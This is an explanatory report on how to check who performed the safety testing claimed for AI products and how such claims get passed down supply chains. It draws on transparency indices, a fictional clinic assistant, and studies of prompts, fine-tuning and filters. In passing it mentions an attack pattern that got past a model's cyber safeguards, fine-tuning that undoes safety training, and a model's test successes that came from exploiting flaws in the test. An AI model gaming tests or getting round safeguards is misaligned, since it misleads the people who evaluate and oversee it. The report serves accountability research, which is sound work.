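# Checking who actually performed the safety testing claimed in AI product disclosures

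## What does a claim of safety testing assert, and what would it take to check it?

Companies that sell AI products often describe the safety work behind them, for example by stating on a product page that specialists attacked the system to look for weaknesses or that filters block harmful answers. A safety-testing claim is a statement in a product's documentation that a named or implied party tested the product for safety or added a safeguard to it. Most customers cannot repeat the tests, so they have to decide how much to rely on the claim.

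A claim of safety testing is harder to check when more than one company builds the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The company that tested the model is therefore often not the one selling the product, and it tested only one part of what the customer buys.

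### The vocabulary of testing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. It is routine in computer security, where a team plays the attacker. A red team testing a chatbot might write prompts designed to draw out instructions for a weapon, or hide commands in a web page that the system will read. An evaluation is a planned test with a scoring rule, such as a fixed set of questions marked in a fixed way.

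A red team can prove that a system has a weakness by breaking it, but if the team fails, it has shown only that its members did not find one with the time and tools they had. An evaluation produces a score that others can compare, but the score covers only the behaviour the evaluation's designers thought to include.

A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce harm. Some mitigations are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others, such as an output filter, are separate software around the model, so two products can share a model and differ in their protection. Developers describe their tests, risks and safeguards in published reports called system cards, which vary in depth. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), many red-teaming campaigns are private and produce only terse summaries, with little detail on method and little chance of reproducing the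 work.

Definitions of red teaming also vary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it broadly as any systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for stress-testing specific safeguards, and lists three other kinds of outside work separately. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer surveys. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine the developer's methods and results without repeating the experiments. A company could describe any of these four kinds of work as testing by outside experts.

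### Who is in the chain

Four roles matter. The developer trains the model. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The integrator builds a product on a model it accesses through an API. The deployer puts the product to use. One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which provides models and runs its own chatbot. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, counts hosting services among the actors people often overlook.

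The model and the product are different things. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the car around it. According to BSA, developers know how they built the model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed but usually have no direct view of the model's development. Deployers know their particular use of the system but little about the model's training.

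BSA has an interest here because it wants the law to limit each company's duties to its role, but researchers without that interest describe the same gaps. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), each member of the chain keeps its knowledge of risks to itself, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when the parts interact. One example is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a company places ahead of the user's words. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others knowing. If the model then behaves badly, an integrator may be unable to tell whether its own prompt, another organisation's or the combination caused the problem.

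### One sentence, taken apart

Consider a sentence that could appear under almost any product: "Our assistant has been red-teamed by independent experts."

"Our assistant" should mean the product the customer will use, including its prompt, tools and filters. The experts may have had access only to a model, perhaps an unfinished one. In its entry for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Over several months, they had access to snapshots of the model (fixed versions of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts) at different stages of training and safety mitigation. The claim "Experts red-teamed GPT-4o" is therefore true, but it refers to several versions of the model.

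A reader also cannot tell whether the model was tested with its safeguards on. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safeguards. Testing without them measures what the model can do, while testing with them measures how well the safeguards hold. A reader who doesn't know which test was done can conclude almost nothing from the result.

Calling testing "independent" raises questions about money and control. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings. The assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about its unreleased models. These terms exist for ordinary reasons, but they give the company being tested a say in what outsiders learn. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for mandatory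 disclosure of financial relationships, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

The claim that a model "has been red-teamed" gives no date or method, though both matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to state the model and its settings, the tools, the safeguards, the budget and the checks for misleading scores. It cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%. It also describes how METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the figure to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test.

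Last, the sentence doesn't include the test's result. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on all the malicious queries in the test. It would be true to say that independent experts had red-teamed the model, but that statement would leave out this result.

### Four questions

For anyone checking such a claim, these gaps come down to four questions:

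1. Did the test take place? An answer needs a record of what the testers did and what they found.
2. Who did it? This includes who paid and who controlled publication.
3. On which system? The answer names the snapshot, the prompt, the tools and the safeguards that were switched on.
4. Does the result still hold? That depends on the date of the test and on every change since.

Good answers to all four questions don't show whether the test itself was adequate. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Answering the four questions is verification, so a customer could confirm every detail of a test that was too easy.

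### The clinic's appointment assistant

A fictional case shows how the answers can differ. A clinic, the deployer, buys an assistant that replies to patients' messages and books, moves and cancels their appointments. A small software company, the integrator, wrote the system prompt and connected the assistant to the clinic's calendar. The integrator accesses the model through a cloud company, the host. Another company, the developer, trained the model.

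In March the developer hired outside experts to attack the current snapshot of its model. They tested the model alone, without the integrator's prompt or the calendar, and the developer published a summary in its system card. In June the product moved to a newer snapshot. In September the clinic's manager read on the integrator's website that "our assistant has been red-teamed by independent experts".

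| What the manager might take the sentence to mean | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Outside experts red-teamed a model | Yes, in March |
| The integrator arranged the red teaming | No, the developer did |
| The experts were independent | Of the integrator, yes; the developer paid them |
| They tested the model that patients use now | No, the product changed snapshots in June |
| They tested the assistant | No, at no date |

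The integrator's statement is an inherited claim, meaning that it is about a product but relies on another company's testing of a component. Such testing has value. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. If the March experts found that the model readily gave dangerous medical advice, the clinic would want to know, because the June snapshot might well have the same fault.

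But they could not have discovered whether a patient can talk the assistant into revealing someone else's appointment, because they had no calendar to attack. Brundage and his co-authors call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system by one isolated part. Testing in general carries a similar risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones.

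The change in June is a separate problem. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, point out that updating an upstream model can break the products built on it or make them behave unexpectedly. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions fail. For the clinic, one condition would have been that the product still runs the March snapshot, so the finding would have lapsed in June, three months before the manager read about it.

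The manager needs facts from three companies to establish all this. The developer knows what the experts did, the host can tell which snapshot it serves, and the integrator knows its own prompt and tools. The clinic has probably signed a contract with only one of them.

### Three ways for a claim to fail

A claim of safety testing is most plainly false when the test never happened. To check, an investigator would look for the contract, the testers' notes and logs of the attacks, and ask the supposed testers whether they did the work.

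A misattributed claim credits a real test to a party that did not do it. Suppose the integrator had written "we red-teamed our assistant" based on the March exercise. The integrator could produce a genuine report, so the claim would pass a check that only confirmed that a report exists. Checking the names of the tester and its client would reveal the misattribution.

A safety claim based on a real test of a different system is harder to catch, because every document may be authentic and every company may believe what it wrote. The investigator has to check whether the configuration in the test report has the same model snapshot, prompt, tools and filters as the product in use. The clinic's assistant fails this check. The website's wording also misattributes the test if a reasonable customer would take it to mean that the integrator had arranged the work.

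Public information is often not detailed enough to distinguish these cases. For HubSpot's Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI models, Staufer and colleagues found that the firm PacketLabs had done penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a computer system), but found no published method or results. Nothing suggests that the test did not happen, but an outsider cannot tell what it covered or whether it applies to the current product.

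### Verifiable claims and two kinds of attestation

The idea that AI companies should make checkable statements took shape at a workshop in April 2019. A year later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined "verifiable claims" as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They argued that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the information available, and made ten recommendations, including third-party auditing, red-team exercises, audit trails and secure hardware. They also cautioned that knowing a laboratory has a red team can raise trust only to the extent that its red-teaming practices are effective and it demonstrably uses them.

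They also drew on a method from safety engineering, common in the nuclear and aviation industries, that separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that links the two. In the clinic's case, the claim is that the assistant is safe for patients, and the evidence is the March test. The argument is missing, and it would have to show why findings about a bare model in March carry over to a newer model with a prompt and access to a calendar.

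Later work has defined the problem more precisely but has not solved it. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US government agency NTIA endorsed independent evaluation as a way to verify claims about AI systems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists among its unsolved questions how to verify that the audited model version is the one in deployment and that safeguards are in place there. The auditing scheme in Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper covers companies that develop the most capable systems but not those that only integrate them, so it would not cover the clinic's supplier.

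Accounting and computing each offer a partial answer, and both call it attestation. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, describes an accountant's attestation as a report on a subject, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334* describes attestation in computing, where a machine produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a third party decides whether to trust the machine. It gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. An accountant could examine the integrator's statement about the March red teaming. A machine's attestation could help establish what software the host is running in September, but it would not show the clinic whether anyone had tested that software.

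## What do companies disclose about who did the testing?

The clinic's manager cannot inspect the companies' test records, so the manager has to start with the documents the companies have published. Several research groups have reviewed such documents using a fixed list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Together, the reviews cover finished products, the underlying models, reports on individual tests and written safety policies. On the whole, companies disclose more about what they tested than about who did the testing, and they almost never say when a result stops being valid.

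### AI agents on sale

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about 30 agents on 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that people can use without programming skills and that either attract wide public interest or come from a major company. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents. Each researcher took a group of fields across all 30 agents, which kept the judgements consistent across products. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the group settled 37 discrepancies by discussion.

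Under their coding rules, a test of the underlying model did not count as a test of the agent unless the company had put that test in context. An integrator therefore could not normally fill the safety fields by linking to its model supplier's system card.

Under that rule, 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no information about third-party testing. The researchers found documented third-party testing for three agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All of these products come from companies that train their own models, rather than from integrators that build on another company's model.

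The gaps are widest in products for businesses. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent. Across platforms that automate office work, 66% of these fields are empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Companies selling the office platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security.

Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Its entries for internal evaluation and third-party testing both cite the system card for one model, Opus 4.5. The third-party test in that card is a red-teaming benchmark for tool use by the security company Gray Swan. But customers can run Claude Code on any Claude model, and the default depends on their subscription, so customers who want to rely on the Gray Swan result first have to check whether they are using Opus 4.5.

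These figures are counts of published documents, not tests. The researchers wrote "None found" where they had found no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. They read documents only in English and Mandarin. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but 23% replied, and only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The home page of the AI Agent Index overstates the finding by saying that 23 agents "have no third-party testing". A company may have commissioned a test and kept the report private, or may show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody tested the product, but it is a good reason to ask the seller.

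The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page describes the data as a snapshot from the end of 2025, and the project's website presents that edition as current. Some of these companies may have published more since then.

### HubSpot's Breeze

HubSpot, which sells customer relationship management software, discloses more than many of the sellers in the Index. Its Breeze product lets customers build agents from templates. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot puts a protective layer called PurpleLlama around the model and holds certifications such as SOC 2, a standard for how service companies control data.

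Knowing that PacketLabs did the penetration testing partly answers the question of who tested the product. But without a published method, a customer cannot tell whether the firm attacked the agents or only the ordinary web application around them. The customer also cannot tell whether the testers tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. It is also unclear which model was involved, because HubSpot's software automatically selects one of OpenAI's models.

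A test of a platform like Breeze could hardly cover every agent its customers build, because customers write part of the prompt, choose the agent's tools and decide which actions need a person's approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

HubSpot also runs a trust centre, a public site about its security, which lists controls for its AI features, such as a ban on third parties training models on customer data. The site matches these controls to numbered items in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Customers can see which recommendation each control is meant to meet, but this is not evidence that anyone tested the control.

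### Developers and their models

If the integrator publishes little, the customer can turn to the company that trained the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

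The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new, the researchers had tightened others, and the sample of companies had changed. The results for 2025 are more useful here than the trend:

| What the developer disclosed | Developers (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
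| Results of risk evaluations, published at release | 4 |
| Evaluations of how well mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk evaluations | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the mitigation evaluations | 0 |

Five companies named their outside evaluators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not, although other companies build agents on its Gemini models. Amazon was not among the four companies that published risk results at release, so its customers, much like HubSpot's, had a tester's name but too little information to judge the test. Only IBM released enough information for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluations.

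Wan and colleagues suggest that the first row differs from the rest because good capability results help to sell a model, whereas published risk results could expose the company to lawsuits from customers who suffer harm. The scores apply to flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are better evidence of the companies' habits than of what a current model's documents disclose.

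### What outsiders test for themselves

Outside researchers also test models without a contract with the developer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with developers' own reporting. It examines 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release, including academic papers and leaderboards. Both sets were scored on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

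Of the 248 later sources, 211 were entirely third-party and 17 entirely first-party. In the other 20, a model provider had tested both its own model and other companies' models. The researchers treated the results on its own model as first-party and the rest as third-party. This rule is consistent, but it means that a competitor with an obvious interest in the outcome can count as a third party. The label "third-party" therefore shows only that the tester did not make the model.

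Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they could not make up for everything the developers left out. Only a developer can report with authority on where its data came from, what the model cost, what infrastructure it used and how it treated its content moderators.

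The researchers also asked commercial and non-profit developers why they disclose so little on these subjects. The interviews indicated that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help customers adopt the product or the company needs them for compliance. Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fit this account. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses had an average score more than double that of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. Developers seem likely to disclose more when their buyers ask, although the business-focused group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

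The comparison between developers and outsiders has limits. Reuel and colleagues studied models rather than finished products, and they left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Those evaluations cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. Outsiders can study bias with ordinary access to a model, but tests for dangerous capabilities often need the developer's cooperation. Reuel and colleagues also disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

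### Promises to test

A company can also point to its frontier safety framework, which is its published policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. The framework sets out what the company intends to do, so it cannot show that a particular test took place. Developers refer to a safety framework for half of the agents in the AI Agent Index, but disclose any internal safety results for only five.

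*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so that readers can challenge individual judgements. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

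The researchers assessed written commitments, not practice, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a low score does not show that a company tests badly. They also found a more serious problem for anyone checking a claim. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company writes that it "tests in line with our framework", and the framework leaves the decision to the company, almost any conduct would fit the statement. The claim is then not falsifiable, as Brundage and his co-authors' 2020 definition of a verifiable claim requires it to be.

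Stelling and colleagues also found few arrangements for independent checks of the work inside the companies. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clear justification, so readers need the version from the date of a test to know what the company had promised at the time.

### Which of the four questions a typical report answers

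The fullest disclosures are reports on specific evaluations. A typical report names the model and describes the test, which provides some evidence that the test took place and partly identifies the system tested. It gives less information about who the testers were, very little about how the company chose and paid them, and none about when the result stops being valid.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators, on how fully they described the testing. Each kind of information received 0 if it was missing, 1 if coverage was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.75 for who they were, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, meaning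 how the testers were selected and paid.

| Question | Information in the report | Reports (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | The testers' expertise | 12 |
| Who did it? | The testers' background | 3 |
| Who did it? | Selection of testers, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| On which system? | Level of access to the model, computing resources or time | 7 |
| Does the result still hold? | Conditions under which the result becomes obsolete | 0 |

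The scores measure how thoroughly people reported their testing, not how well they tested. Testers could get full marks for the item on outside review by saying they had none and explaining why. A detailed report is still the tester's own account, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that even complete reporting would leave the problem of checking whether the information is accurate.

The count of three reports that gave details of selection and contracts overstates how much was disclosed about who did the testing. Those reports mostly gave such details about people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison with the model's performance, not about the core testing team. Outside evaluators did no better than developers. The reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government safety institutes all scored zero for integrity, which means that a reader could not check the integrity of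 the work from the report, not that the work lacked it.

The researchers interviewed ten experts, who helped explain the omissions. Some evaluators run out of time, and some believe that technical detail is enough to show the quality of their work. People in the field mostly judge an evaluator by its reputation and their impressions of its earlier work, which a clinic manager who has never heard of METR cannot do. Only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers read called for reports to disclose the testers' access and resources.

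The missing information on access weakens the answer to "On which system?". A report can name the right model but omit whether its safeguards were on during testing, or whether the testers had a few days or several months. Reporting also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents in the sample had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so a customer who sees one good report from a developer cannot assume the next will be as informative. Reporting may have improved since the sample ended. In its 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks testers for several of the details that were missing.

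None of the 20 reports gave conditions under which its findings would lapse, such as further training of the model or a change to the components around it. Customers would therefore have to watch for changes themselves, which developers do not always make easy. All 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that companies building on such models may struggle to make sure they are using the right version. The integrator might then not know that the model had changed since the test, and so could not tell the clinic.

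## How does one company's testing end up in another company's claims?

Companies can inherit testing claims without any dishonesty. Each company in the chain shortens what the previous one published, leaving out the details a customer would need to check the claim. An integrator can also keep citing an outdated test because it doesn't know its model has changed.

### From a system card to a clinic's leaflet

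Suppose the clinic's manager traces the red-teaming claim back to its origin and finds four documents:

1. In its system card, the developer describes the March red teaming and lists the weaknesses that the experts found.
2. In its catalogue of models, the host shortens this to "red-teamed by independent experts".
3. On its website, the integrator repeats the host's line but applies it to "our assistant".
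4. In a leaflet for patients, the clinic writes that independent experts have checked its booking assistant for safety.

By the fourth document, the claim no longer includes the date or the model snapshot tested, and it presents a search for weaknesses as an assurance that there are none. Possibly nobody outside the developer has read the testers' findings.

Companies may also repeat test results without the details needed to interpret them. Researchers often use a second model as a judge to classify each answer as harmful or not. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the judge's instructions on answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording the instructions without changing their structure caused most of the variation. If a host repeats "13%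 harmful responses" without the judge's instructions, readers can't compare that figure with others.

Each company sees only its own part of the chain, so none is well placed to notice such losses. Auditing the finished application only partly solves this. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that such an audit may reveal a bad outcome but often not which component caused it, because components can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another's effects.

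### When a borrowed result is good evidence

Relying on another company's test is often sensible. If a thousand integrators use the same model snapshot, a thousand separate tests of whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent would mostly duplicate one another. The scale of this reuse is visible among open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. Of the 18 direct descendants, 13 are only compressed copies.

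Integrators also lack the access that some tests need, because they normally cannot switch off the developer's safeguards or examine the weights through an API. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company outsources part of its work to a supplier, and they have rules for relying on the supplier's controls.

Another company's test result is good evidence about a product if the product runs the same model snapshot, keeps the same safeguards and serves the same kind of use as in the test. Whether the snapshot is the same depends on the host as well as the integrator, because a host can serve a different model from the one it advertises. Differences in use are easy to overlook. A finding that the model refuses to help with weapons applies reasonably well to the clinic's assistant, but the experts who tested the model in March did so without a calendar, so their findings don't cover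 bookings.

An integrator can test its own additions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, evaluated a model during training by running fixed versions of its real server software and editor, so that the model behaved as it would for customers. Cursor was measuring coding ability, but an integrator could use the same setup to test safety. For example, the clinic's supplier could run its assistant on a copy of the calendar filled with invented patients.

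### A new system prompt

The most common thing an integrator adds is a system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured its effect by giving 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with one priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. To analyze refusals, they used 400 harmful requests from one benchmark and 450 requests from another that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only look dangerous.

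A count of refusals would have confused two effects. A model may refuse more harmful requests because it distinguishes them better from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. Call the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses H, and the share of safe requests that it refuses F. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

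d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse.

The average c was 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and the shift went the same way in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the experiment, those two values imply the following refusal rates:

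| Priority in the system prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 74% | 4% |
| Refusing | 82% | 7% |

Clarifying questions and safe alternatives counted as non-refusals, so not every non-refusal was harmful. Even so, a refusal rate the developer measured under one prompt may differ by several points under the integrator's prompt.

More explicit instructions made the models more likely to refuse but had much less effect on d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of model accounted for about 91% of the variation in d′ once the other factors were set aside, compared with 8% for the family of prompt. This supports a limited kind of inheritance, because a developer's finding about d′ should hold up better under a new prompt than a refusal rate does.

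The exact figures are uncertain. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 28 to 30 requests each from the second benchmark. A small model classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels 69% of the time. The prompts in their study were also simpler than real ones. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, found that they consist mostly of operational instructions rather than language about values or refusals. The clinic's prompt probably contains more about practical matters such as opening hours than about harm.

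On other tasks a prompt can matter much more. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's prompt separately on a security task. With a neutral user prompt, replacing a neutral system prompt with a security-focused one raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall, the share of true cases it caught, from 52.8% to 98.5%. Adding a security-focused user prompt lowered recall to 85.7%. Each instruction helped on its own, but the two together worked less well than the system prompt alone, which makes it hard to predict a product's behaviour from tests of its parts. Recall does not count false alarms, so these figures do not establish that the model's judgement improved.

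### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a clinic's past correspondence. It changes the weights, so the result is a new snapshot, even if the integrator keeps the old name.

Researchers have worried for several years that further training can damage a model's safety. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues found that a few malicious examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction datasets could weaken it too. Other researchers saw the same effect when adapting models to biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so modest further training can disturb it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety. Screening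 the training data for harmful content would not have caught these examples, because they were harmless.

Newer evidence is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers for a patient-care robot. Safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models but fell in three other families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. Training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it refuse less often, but the UltraMedical result suggests that careful design can avoid this.

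An integrator cannot assume that fine-tuning has made the model less safe, or that training on medical material has made it safer for patients. The developer tested the model before fine-tuning changed its weights, so someone has to test the fine-tuned version.

### Compression, filters, retrieval and tools

There is less evidence on the remaining changes. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Neumann and Singh list it among the components that can alter a system's behaviour, but their argument is conceptual and they don't measure the effect.

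Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, a model that sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network, called experts. According to Cursor's technical report, small numerical differences between its training software and the software serving the model could send the same token to different experts. Cursor had to record the server's choices and replay them in training so that both used the same experts. Two hosts with identical weights may therefore run slightly different computations, and quantization introduces further numerical differences. A host would have to measure how much this changes refusals.

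Filters are separate software, so a model can lose its filter when it changes host. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two versions of one open model. The developer hosted one with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on, while another company hosted the official weights with neither. The comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two services, but it cannot isolate the filter's effect because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed together.

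When Cursor ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of them, and Cursor scored each as zero. The score therefore depended on the filters as well as the model.

The same results suggest how much the surrounding software can affect a model's score. On another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 with Cursor's prompts and tools, while its developer had reported 73.0. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, and the benchmark does not measure safety, but an integrator that quoted the developer's number would have overstated its own result.

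Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, can cause problems even if every part works as designed. Neumann and Singh imagine a mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and the software fetches their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a crisis response, so a remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report. A test of the language model alone would not reveal the problem, because the model received a crisis plan and followed it. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings about prompts hold once a product adds retrieved documents and tool outputs.

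### Model cards and their descendants

Developers of open models publish their claims in model cards, which describe a model's performance, uses and risks. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses an open model can publish the result on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing such models, and copy or rewrite the original model's card.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About 67% had a model card, with a median length of roughly 238 words. Descendants' cards tended to be shorter than those of the models they were built from, and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent.

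The study did not count safety statements copied word for word, so it cannot show how often a descendant model's card repeats a test that was run on its ancestor. It does show that a descendant's documents are a poor record of what it inherited. Even licences changed, generally towards more permissive terms, and sometimes departed from the original developer's conditions.

Other surveys found large gaps in what the cards cover:

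| Information on the card | Share of models | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 32% | 159,000 models |
| Information about bias | 18% | 159,000 models |
| Training datasets | 14% | 159,000 models |
| Evaluation metrics | Over 90% | 100 cards |
| Uses outside the model's intended scope | About 60% | 100 cards |

The larger sample comes from work by Pepe and colleagues, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), and the smaller comes from *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). They are not directly comparable, since the larger includes a vast number of obscure models and the smaller is a selection of 100 cards. If a card gives an evaluation score but doesn't describe the training data, the reader can't tell whether the score belongs to this model or its parent, or what training came between them.

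### Cursor's Composer 2

A customer can trace an inherited claim only if the seller names the model its product is built on. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run" and did not name the model that run started from.

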